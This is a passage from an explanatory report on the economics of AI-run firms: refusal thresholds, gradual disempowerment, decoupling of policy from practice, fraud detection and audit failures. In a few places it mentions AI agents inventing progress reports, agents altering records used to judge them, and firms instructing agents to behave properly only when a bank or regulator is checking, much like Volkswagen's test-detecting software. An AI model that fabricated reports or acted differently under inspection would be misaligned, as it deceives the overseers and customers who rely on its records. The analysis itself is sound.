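| Net gain or loss | +$13 | −$40 |
| Highest refusal rate it could bear | 36% | 3% |

With these numbers, the software seller could lose more than a third of its customers and still beat its conventional rival, but the clinic would fall behind if one patient in twenty refused to use it.

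Some refusals are too large for any saving to cover. If a bank's decision stops a firm from collecting any money, *r* is 1 and the saving would have to exceed the whole price. A viable business can't save that much, because it was already spending less than the price. A gatekeeper with this much power can force an AI-run firm to change, however efficient the firm is, unless the firm has another way to trade.

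### One human or none?

The software seller's $20 saving is relative to a rival that employs people in the usual way. But the rival could buy the same agents, have them do the same work and keep a single human director. An AI-run firm would then save only the cost of that director.

If the director costs $60,000 a year and the firm has 2,000 subscribers, the AI-run firm saves $2.50 per subscriber each month. Extra finance and compliance take $2 of that, and a 1 percent refusal rate uses up the remaining 50 cents. With 20,000 subscribers, the saving is 25 cents, which no longer covers the extra finance and compliance.

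Competition could therefore remove most of a company's managers and still leave one person in place. For larger firms, a director's salary is small compared with the trouble that having no director would cause. But for a firm with 100 subscribers paying $50 a month, a full-time director would cost all of its revenue. That firm would have a strong reason to do without one, or to pay someone a small fee to be director in name only.

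### When refusals fall as adopters multiply

If Japan's experience is a guide, a smaller share of people may refuse to deal with AI-run firms as such firms become common. Suppose half of the software seller's customers would refuse if it were the only AI-run firm in its market, and this share falls steadily to zero as AI-run firms take over the market. The share who refuse is then *r* = 0.5 × (1 − *x*), where *x* is AI-run firms' share of the market.

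The software seller can bear a refusal rate of up to 36 percent, which this formula gives when *x* is 28 percent. That share is the tipping point. Below it, AI-run firms do worse than their rivals and tend to disappear. Above it, they do better, and each new one makes the next more acceptable, until they dominate the market. The clinic's tipping point would be 93 percent, which AI-run clinics would be unlikely ever to reach through competition alone.

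A market can pass its tipping point in several ways. AI-run firms that face fewer refusals than average, such as small online sellers whose customers never ask who runs them, can profit from the start and increase the number of AI-run firms. Investors may cover other firms' early losses. Cheaper or better AI could also remove the tipping point. If the software seller's saving rose from $20 to $30, it could withstand a refusal rate of 56 percent, and even the first AI-run firm in the market would gain more from the saving than it lost to refusals.

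The process can also reverse. If a scandal raised the initial refusal rate from 50 to 80 percent, the tipping point would move from 28 to 55 percent of the market. AI-run firms that together held a 40 percent share would go from growing to shrinking, including those uninvolved in the scandal.

All this assumes that the number of unconventional companies influences the people who refuse to deal with them. Having many such companies may well reassure a cautious customer or make a journalist lose interest, but a legal duty doesn't lapse because many firms would like to avoid it, as American cannabis companies have found.

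### Getting paid without a bank

An AI-run firm that a bank turns away might use a stablecoin instead, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Whoever holds the cryptographic key to a balance can spend it, and software can hold a key. An AI agent could therefore take payment from a customer and pay a supplier without a bank officer asking who is responsible for the firm.

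Accepting payment in tokens would make the refusal partial rather than total, since the firm would lose only the customers who don't pay that way. If the imaginary software seller had no bank account and faced no other refusals, it would need at least 64 percent of its customers to pay in tokens. The clinic would need 97 percent. A seller of tools to cryptocurrency traders might reach 64 percent, but a seller of invoicing software to plumbers probably would not.

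Spending the money is harder. Landlords, employees and tax offices generally want ordinary currency, and the exchanges that convert tokens into it often check their customers' identity. Some issuers can also freeze tokens they have already sold. A firm that avoids its bank may therefore still be blocked later by an exchange or a token issuer.

Trade between agents could postpone the point at which an AI-run company has to win over human buyers or use a bank. One firm's agent might sell translations to another's and spend the tokens it earns on data from a third. But agents run on computers, so at least one of these firms has to pay for computing and electricity. If its suppliers insist on a card or a bank transfer, that firm still needs the banking system. Andon Labs' shops are far from this arrangement, since they sold mainly to walk-in customers.

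### Does competition make institutions need people less?

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions that use it gain an advantage over those that keep relying on people. People could then gradually lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

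In the inequality, *s* would keep growing as AI improved, while *r* and *k* would shrink as customers, insurers and lenders came to rely on AI too. Job cuts in Japan followed part of this pattern. A convention that protected employees became much weaker once enough companies had ignored it, even though the public still valued it.

One objection is that competition can make organizations more responsive to the people they serve, as it did when the liberal arts colleges broke with convention because students wanted different courses. An AI-run firm without employees would still need customers, and it would lose them to competitors if it ignored them. But this protects people only while they have money to spend, and most adults earn that money in the kind of jobs that AI would take over.

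Another objection is that laws and other rules help determine what competition rewards. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts a mathematical model from evolutionary biology to companies that use AI agents. In the model, selection acts among companies and among the people and agents inside them, and institutional rules affect which behaviour succeeds at each level. The argument is mainly theoretical, but in terms of the inequality, a government could raise *k* by fining firms that have no accountable human, or push *r* close to 1 by forbidding banks to serve them. A government that competes with others to attract companies may be reluctant to do either.

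Even without new laws, competition probably wouldn't push most larger firms to remove their last person, because a director costs little per customer. But that director would do little to preserve the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Companies have had to listen to their employees because the work stopped without them. A single director who approves what agents have already decided lacks that power, because the firm could replace that person within a day.

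## How often do organizations conform only on paper, and how often are they caught?

An AI-run firm that needs approval could adopt the policies and job titles that outsiders expect without changing how it operates. Human companies often do this. Researchers who compared large American corporations' promises on executive pay and share purchases with their actions found that the companies never delivered more than half of what they had promised. The best estimate is that outsiders detect only about a third of fraud at such companies. AI could make the paperwork almost free to produce, and a complete set of policies would then reveal little about how a firm is run.

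### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan expected a gap between an organization's formal structure and its work, which sociologists call decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

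*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) recounts a 1991 study in which Lauren Edelman and colleagues found a gap between policy and practice at a small liberal arts college. The college's affirmative action officer had issued formal statements that satisfied equal-opportunity law but kept discretion over hiring and promotion. A year later, Edelman observed that organizations are often unwilling to give up managerial control, as carrying out such plans would require.

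An AI-run lender would show means-ends decoupling if it required a person to approve every loan and that person approved 400 a day, or about one every 70 seconds. An inspector checking whether the reviews took place would find a signed approval for each loan, even though the reviewer had no time to spot a bad one. AI agents could follow written procedures more consistently than busy employees do, so AI-run firms might have fewer unused policies than human firms but more policies that are followed without achieving their purpose.

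Decoupling can also happen without anyone planning it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. In an AI-run firm, the agent that answers the bank's questions might write a refund policy that the agent handling refunds never receives.

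### Pay plans and share buybacks

Most early evidence of decoupling came from case studies, which could not show how common it was. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, counted instances among 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. Shareholders wanted proof that chief executives were working for them, and many boards responded with long-term incentive plans meant to align executives' pay with shareholders' interests. Companies granted no shares through 54 percent of these plans.

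Unused plans were especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and at those that had performed poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans than later ones, which may mainly have wanted to look respectable. If human-oversight boards became standard among AI-run firms, the last firms to set one up might therefore be the most likely to ignore it.

Westphal and Zajac then looked at share buybacks. In a buyback plan, a company announces that it will buy a certain number of its own shares, without saying when. Buying the shares gives shareholders cash that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. The 412 companies in the study adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

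Companies with a plan bought an average of 9 percent of the shares available under it each year. At that pace they would have bought roughly 40 percent after five years. They had done about the same under their earlier plans, leaving an average of 57 percent of the shares unbought.

A company may leave a buyback unfinished without having meant to deceive anyone, for example because it ran short of cash or found its shares too expensive. Deliberately announcing a larger buyback than the company expects to make is illegal, according to *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, but companies have a reason to do it because share prices usually rise after the announcement.

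Westphal and Zajac therefore controlled for cash flow, debt and performance. Companies still bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by chairing it or having been in office when most directors joined. They also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buybacks unfinished, presumably because the directors had learned that nothing bad happened to those companies. A platform that runs agents for thousands of firms could spread that lesson much faster than a few shared directors.

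These influences explain only a little of the shortfall. An increase of about one standard deviation in the chief executive's power lowered yearly purchases by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9%. Purchases differed by 2 points between companies whose contacts had bought every promised share and companies whose contacts had bought none.

Shareholders did not reliably punish empty promises. In a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, Westphal and Zajac found that share prices could rise significantly after purely symbolic reforms, which also deterred more substantive ones (*Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, 1998). Fashion seems to have mattered too. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors reacted badly to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and favourably afterwards, as ideas about good corporate practice changed.

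One reason may be that an investor who doubts a plan can still profit if other investors believe it. A bank has no such reason to accept an AI-run firm's word, since it bears the consequences if the firm is a fraud. But a bank officer who only has to show that the file is complete might accept an oversight policy without asking whether anyone follows it.

### When do companies keep their promises?

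Inspection seems to make organizations more likely to do what they promise. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

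The finding about threats counts against the argument that legitimacy will keep AI-run firms understandable. Coercion is the pressure such firms are most certain to face, and "appoint a director or lose your account" is an explicit threat. If AI-run firms behaved like these facilities, they would appoint the director but might give that person no real work. Close inspection would help, but a bank that closely inspected every small customer would spend more on inspections than it earns from most of those accounts.

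The facilities that volunteered without a threat may already have intended to comply, so removing threats would not necessarily make anyone more sincere. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

In both the pay study and the pollution study, weak performers were less likely to follow through on their promises, so promises were least reliable at the organizations that outsiders had most reason to want to change. A bank can look up an old company's record before deciding how far to trust its policies, but a new AI-run firm has no record.

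### How much fraud goes undetected?

Researchers could measure unused pay plans and unfinished buybacks because companies published both the promise and the result. Fraud is harder to count, since the only visible cases are the ones that somebody exposed. If 3 percent of companies are exposed, then 3 percent committed fraud if outsiders detect every case, but 9 percent did if they detect a third. In general,

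share committing fraud = share exposed ÷ share of frauds detected

and nobody can observe the last quantity directly.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated it from an accident of history. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to search the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for the next scandal among the same companies. The economists' method, in the final version of the paper, has four steps:

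1. Count the frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, separately for 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies.
2. Assume that companies in the two groups had been equally likely to commit fraud.
3. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients.
4. Divide the exposure rate at the other companies by the rate at the former Andersen clients. The result is the share of fraud that outsiders detect in normal times.

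For instance, if 9 percent of former Andersen clients and 3 percent of other companies had been exposed, the detected share would be one third. The table gives the actual results for four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases exposed | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud revealed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections of accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
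| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

The economists trust the top two rows most, because new auditors were well placed to find accounting errors but not offenses such as secret price-fixing. Pooling those two measures gives a detected share of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. By that estimate, about 10 percent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (interval 7 to 14 percent), and 41 percent were misstating their accounts beyond clerical error (30 to 55 percent). The securities cases are allegations, since the companies settled them before a verdict.

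The economists' 2014 draft estimated that one quarter of corporate fraud was detected and that one in seven large companies engaged in it. The version released as *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2021) raised the detected share to one third and lowered the share of companies to 11 percent. Zakolyukina's 2018 model of accounting manipulation, which takes a different approach, implies that outsiders detect only 6 percent of such manipulation.

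The estimate that outsiders normally detect a third of frauds is too high if some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, and too low if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. The economists compared the two groups on eight measures from before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, companies in the two groups were exposed at similar rates. Still, the new auditors had strong reasons to be strict about Andersen's work, so some of the extra corrections may reflect harsher judgments rather than hidden misconduct.

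AI-run firms would mostly be much smaller than these companies. Among listed companies with assets of $750 million or less, only 29 percent of the kind of fraud that leads to shareholder lawsuits was detected, compared with 47 percent among large ones, probably because lawyers earn too little from suing a small company. Misconduct of the kinds that lead to account corrections or SEC enforcement was detected at least as often in small companies as in large ones. But a private online business has no public shareholders to sue it and may never have an audit.

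The comparison with AI-run firms is also loose because false accounts cost investors money, which gives people a reason to look for them. A director who signs whatever the AI agents produce may not cost anyone money until something goes wrong, so fewer people would have a reason to check.

### Who exposes the gap?

Employees often expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played an important part in detection, which did not depend mainly on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to speak up if they had inside information or could earn a reward.

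An AI-run firm with no employees would have nobody to overhear a conversation, resent a manager or claim a reward for reporting the firm. An agent could in principle report its own firm, but the owner chooses its instructions and can replace it. The other agents may work around it, as they did in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

Employees who know about cheating do not always expose it. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers at the company knew, but researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Their results, published in 2014, led American regulators to press Volkswagen for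 an explanation, and the company admitted the cheating in 2015.

The cars had passed because their designers knew what the test looked like. The owner of an AI-run firm could do the same by telling the firm's agents to follow the full procedure when a request comes from a bank or regulator, and a shorter one otherwise. A surprise check would be harder to arrange, because anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it, but an outsider can only buy an AI-run firm's product, which may work well even if nobody supervises the firm.

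### When paperwork costs almost nothing

According to economists, a visible form can signal something outsiders can't see, such as whether a firm is well run. The signal works only if adopting the form costs badly run firms more than acceptance is worth to them, and costs well-run firms less than it's worth to them.

Suppose a bank account and insurance are worth $50,000 a year to a firm, and the bank asks for written policies, meeting minutes and monthly risk reports. A well-run firm already holds the meetings and tracks the risks, so writing them up costs it $20,000. A badly run firm has to invent everything and keep it consistent, which takes skilled staff and costs $80,000. Only well-run firms will apply, so the bank can trust a complete file without checking it.

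If AI lowers the cost to $200 for the well-run firm and $500 for the badly run one, both will apply. If half of all firms are badly run, half of the complete files will come from badly run firms, so a complete file won't help the bank tell whether a firm is well run. HurumoAI's agents invented progress reports without being asked to.

Cheaper paperwork does help tiny, well-run firms. A firm that gains only $5,000 a year from acceptance could not have afforded a $20,000 file but can now apply, though the bank cannot tell it from the other applicants.

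Checking can restore the difference between the two kinds of firm. Let *V* be the value of acceptance, *c* the cost of a fake file, *q* the chance that the bank detects it and *L* the penalty if it does. A firm whose file the bank rejects gains nothing, so faking pays as long as

(1 − *q*)*V* > *c* + *qL*

With *V* at $50,000 and *c* at $500, a bank that imposes no penalty would have to detect more than 99 percent of fakes to make faking unprofitable. If it detected one in three, about the estimated detection rate for fraud at large companies, the penalty would have to exceed $98,500, which many small firms could not pay. If a firm has only $10,000 to lose, the bank would have to detect more than 82 percent of fakes.

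A bank could also require something that AI doesn't make easier to provide, such as a $100,000 deposit that a firm loses if it leaves customers unpaid. A well-run firm with a 2 percent chance of that expects to lose $2,000, while a badly run firm with a 60 percent chance expects to lose $60,000, which is more than acceptance is worth to it. The deposit would again separate the two kinds of firm, but it would also shut out well-run firms that can't raise the money. A firm that no human understood could still pass, because the deposit would only show that a firm is likely to pay its customers.

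The buyback studies suggest that people can be slow to abandon a signal that has stopped working. Investors often rewarded companies for announcing buybacks, even though a company could easily announce one it didn't intend to complete. Banks and customers might similarly keep asking for policies and minutes long after AI had made them worthless as evidence.

### Can a policy adopted for show become real?

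A policy that a company adopts only to please outsiders may still change how the company acts. Someone hired as a token safety officer may take the job seriously, and employees or customers can quote the company's own words back to it. Regulators can also start enforcing a promise that they had only kept on file.

An AI-run firm has fewer people who might come to believe in a policy, but it could put one into practice much more easily. A human company has to train its staff and persuade managers to change their habits. The owner of a firm made of software could add the policy to every agent's instructions in minutes, as the kind of explicit step that Moltbook's agents followed. If following a policy takes almost as little effort as faking one, some owners will follow it just to avoid the risk of exposure.

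That works best for policies that don't conflict with profit. Requiring approval for refunds over $30 costs little, but requiring a person to understand each major decision before agents act on it would slow the whole firm down. Westphal and Zajac also found that empty promises can become a habit. Companies that had granted nothing under an earlier pay plan later bought back less of their promised shares than companies that had granted everything. The difference was small, about one percentage point a year, but it counts against the hope that conformity deepens with practice.

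The better reason for optimism is that software leaves records an inspector can replay. Nobody can rerun a board meeting to see whether the directors would have rejected a bad loan, but an inspector could give an AI agent the same instructions and loan application again, changing one detail at a time, such as the applicant's income or address. A thousand such trials might show whether the firm's lending policy affects the agent's decisions. They could also reveal means-ends decoupling, if the agent applied the policy every time and still approved loans that were bound to fail.

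To replay a decision, the inspector needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and any outside information it received at the time. Developers retire old models, so that version may no longer be available. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so a replay may show only how often the agent would have made a given decision. The agent might also recognize the trial as a test, as Volkswagen's software did. Mixing trials with ordinary customer requests would make them harder to recognize.

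The original records also have to be genuine, but AI developers and outside researchers have reported agents altering records used to judge them. A bank or regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the firm to send a copy of each record to an outside party as soon as an agent acts, before anyone knows which decisions will matter.

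## Have auditors, rating agencies and certifiers kept bad organizations out?

Private gatekeepers have vouched for some very bad organizations for years, including Enron, Wirecard and a French maker of breast implants, usually while those organizations were paying them. These scandals don't show how often gatekeepers fail, because frauds that an auditor prevents rarely become news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose the auditors of polluting factories, who paid them and who checked their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less.

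### A reputation to lose

An investor can't inspect a company's books, and a patient can't analyse the gel in an implant, so both rely on someone who can. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* describes auditors, securities analysts and lawyers as professionals who pledge their reputations to vouch for information that investors can't easily verify. An auditor's signature is valuable only while people believe it, so an auditor who approves one client's false accounts risks losing other clients.

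Let *F* be the profit an auditor keeps by approving a dishonest client, *R* its profit from all other clients, *q* the chance that the fraud comes to light, and *d* the share of its other business that it would then lose. Approving the false accounts pays if

*F* > *qdR*

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million from the client and $99 million from its other clients. If the chance of exposure is one in three and exposure would cost the auditor a tenth of its other business, the expected loss is $3.3 million, and an auditor that cares only about money will refuse to approve the client. But if the auditor also earns $4 million by selling the same client advice, *F* rises to $5 million, which is more than the expected loss, so the auditor profits by approving.

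Coffee explains the Enron scandal in a similar way. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Arthur Andersen was both its auditor and its consultant. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee said it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than 1 percent of its revenue. He said auditors later came to use audits to meet senior managers and sell them software consulting and management advice. Coffee also argues that the expected legal cost of going along with a client's misbehaviour fell during the 1990s, while the expected benefit rose.

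Andersen lost nearly everything after Enron, so it had good reason to protect its reputation, but that was not enough to prevent the failure. One possible reason is that individual people sign the accounts, and a partner whose career depends on one large client may have much more to lose by refusing than the firm does.

### Ratings paid for by the seller

Rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower won't repay. Before 2008, banks bundled American mortgages into securities, and agencies gave many of those securities their highest grades. When house prices fell across the country, many highly rated securities lost much of their value. The banks that issued the securities had chosen and paid the agencies.

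Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that this arrangement biased the ratings. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one agency judged collateralized debt obligations, which are securities that repackage other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

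Ratings can be too generous even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a risky security for a safe one. An issuer that has a risky security rated by three agencies and publishes only the best rating will get a safe rating 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³), if the agencies' mistakes are independent. An AI-run firm could shop for a certifier in the same way, and its agents could send out hundreds of applications at almost no cost.

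Agencies also relied on models that underestimated how likely borrowers were to default together. For example, a security might fail only if five mortgages all default, each with a 5 percent chance. If the defaults are independent, the security fails about once in 3.2 million cases. If all five borrowers default whenever house prices fall, it fails once in 20, although each mortgage is as risky as before. AI-run firms that use the same AI model could also fail together, so an auditor who treated each firm as a separate risk might approve all of them on the same mistaken assumption.

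### Paperwork that hid the fraud

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that half its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). EY, one of the world's four largest audit firms, had approved its accounts until then.

Wirecard claimed that much of its income came from partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that processed card payments on its behalf. According to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), the judge trying Markus Braun, the former chief executive, said in September that the court had found no sign that this business existed. Braun maintains that it was real and that others stole the profits.

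Cash should be among the easier things to verify, because an auditor can ask the bank directly instead of relying on the client's documents. A truthful answer from the bank would have exposed an invented balance. APAS (2023), the German audit watchdog, concluded that Wirecard's auditors had breached their professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. The Irish Times reports that the watchdog did not formally decide whether EY, Wirecard's audit firm, had acted intentionally or negligently.

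EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts in the summer of 2020, and Wirecard became insolvent that same summer. A gatekeeper's refusal can therefore be very powerful, but this one came years too late.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, with physical evidence as well as documents. PIP filled breast implants with a cheap industrial gel that did not meet health standards. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's procedures, which gave the implants a European mark that allowed their sale in more than 60 countries, according to the news agency EFE. The implants went to 300,000 women, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. Investigators found that employees removed evidence of the cheaper gel before TÜV Rheinland's annual inspections.

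TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the certifier as a victim of the fraud, as the French criminal courts did. PIP had shown TÜV Rheinland's inspectors extensive records of designs, batches and manufacturing, and their job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. The European Court of Justice supported part of this defence in 2017, ruling that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced inspections (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*).

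France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set a stricter standard for suspicious cases in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). A certifier that sees signs of a non-compliant device must examine the devices, check the manufacturer's purchase records or visit unannounced. The court pointed to an inconsistency in the quantity of gel PIP had ordered. Hiding a few drums for a day is much easier than making years of purchases match sales.

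An auditor could check an AI-run firm in a similar way, by comparing its claims with other companies' records. Suppose the firm says that people review all its decisions. Its payroll provider would know how many people it pays, and its model supplier would know how much work its agents do. If two part-time reviewers supposedly approved 50,000 decisions in a month, the auditor would have reason to look further, however good the firm's written procedures were.

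### What the gatekeepers lost

EY suffered much less for its failure than Andersen did. APAS fined the firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that the ban did not cover renewals with existing clients. It also mentions commercial repercussions, including decisions by Commerzbank and the fund manager DWS. For EY, *d* in the inequality was far below 1.

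Investors are still trying to recover money from EY, Wirecard's auditor. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court kept their claims against EY out of a collective case about Wirecard's false accounts, although they can still sue individually, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*. The investors' lawyers acknowledge in Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) that the court considers EY liable only if it caused harm intentionally and immorally, but they believe their evidence meets that standard. If courts apply the standard strictly, these investors will not recover money from EY for carelessness alone.

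Implant patients have also waited a long time. The fraud came to light in March 2010, and in January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to EFE, which cites their lawyer. At 5 percent interest, a payment due in 16 years costs less than half as much in today's money, so slow courts weaken the threat of damages even when the victims win.

According to Prescrire, a French medical journal, the French court also found that TÜV's French subsidiary was close to PIP and had mixed auditing PIP with managing the two companies' financial relationship.

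### How often do gatekeepers fail?

These cases are all famous because a gatekeeper failed. There is no scandal when a dishonest company never sells shares because it could not pass an audit, or when a factory cleans up before the inspector arrives. Even Coffee writes that Enron is too unusual to prove that corporate governance was failing in general.

But hundreds of companies besides Enron had to correct their accounts during the same wave of scandals, according to Fox's *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of Coffee's later book. Large listed companies must be audited, so the estimate that outsiders normally detect only about a third of their frauds is also evidence against auditors. Neither figure, however, measures how many frauds auditors prevented.

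A fairer test would repeat the auditors' measurements across a whole population of audited organizations, whether or not anyone suspected them. Duflo and colleagues did this in Gujarat for all 473 factories that needed a certain kind of pollution audit in two industrial regions. Most of the factories were textile plants.

Since 1996, such factories had been required to hire and pay a certified auditor to visit three times a year and report to the state pollution regulator. The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, limited them to three years in a row with the same factory, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost up to 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

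To check the auditors' reports, independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

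Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The colleges found 44 percent of readings above it, so auditors had hidden about two-thirds of the violations. This rate comes from one badly designed market, and rates in other markets may be very different. The study also had no unaudited factories for comparison, so it can't show whether even the old system deterred some violations.

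### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues, working with the regulator, randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
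4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings in both groups. The table shows the shares their results imply.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
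|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, as measured by the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, as reported by auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

A report that a reading was within the limit was correct at most two-thirds of the time under the old system and at most 92 percent of the time under the new one.

The new system improved auditing without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a factory in the new system. A regulator that tries to fix a corrupt audit market by licensing better people may therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

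The factories responded to more honest reporting by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than in the comparison group. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped.

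Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the regulator was far more likely to penalise large violations. Factories that exceeded a limit by less than 50 percent received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for factories at over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

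Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because auditors reported much higher pollution levels once it began. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could take the money and still report inaccurately, and a factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one.

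Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of roughly $7,300. It might work less well over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Illinois and California write rules for AI audits

Two American states have recently made rules for auditing AI, but neither state's rules target AI-run firms. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which covers developers that train the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Its stricter duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from 2028, these large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply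 with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. California and New York have similar safety laws without the audit requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to an overview by the technology vendor Carahsoft. These rules should help, but the developer still hires the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat, so the auditor may still want next year's contract.

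The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest developer required to have audits. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

California has concentrated on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). One proposal, AB 1405, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would set minimum standards for audits required by state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would also prohibit conflicts of interest and provide for reports of misconduct,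 according to AGORA's summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (March 2026).

A state with a list of enrolled auditors could also assign each developer an auditor, pay that auditor from a common fund and have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few large developers and an auditor may need months to understand one. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments that last longer than a year.

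### Auditing a firm that AI runs

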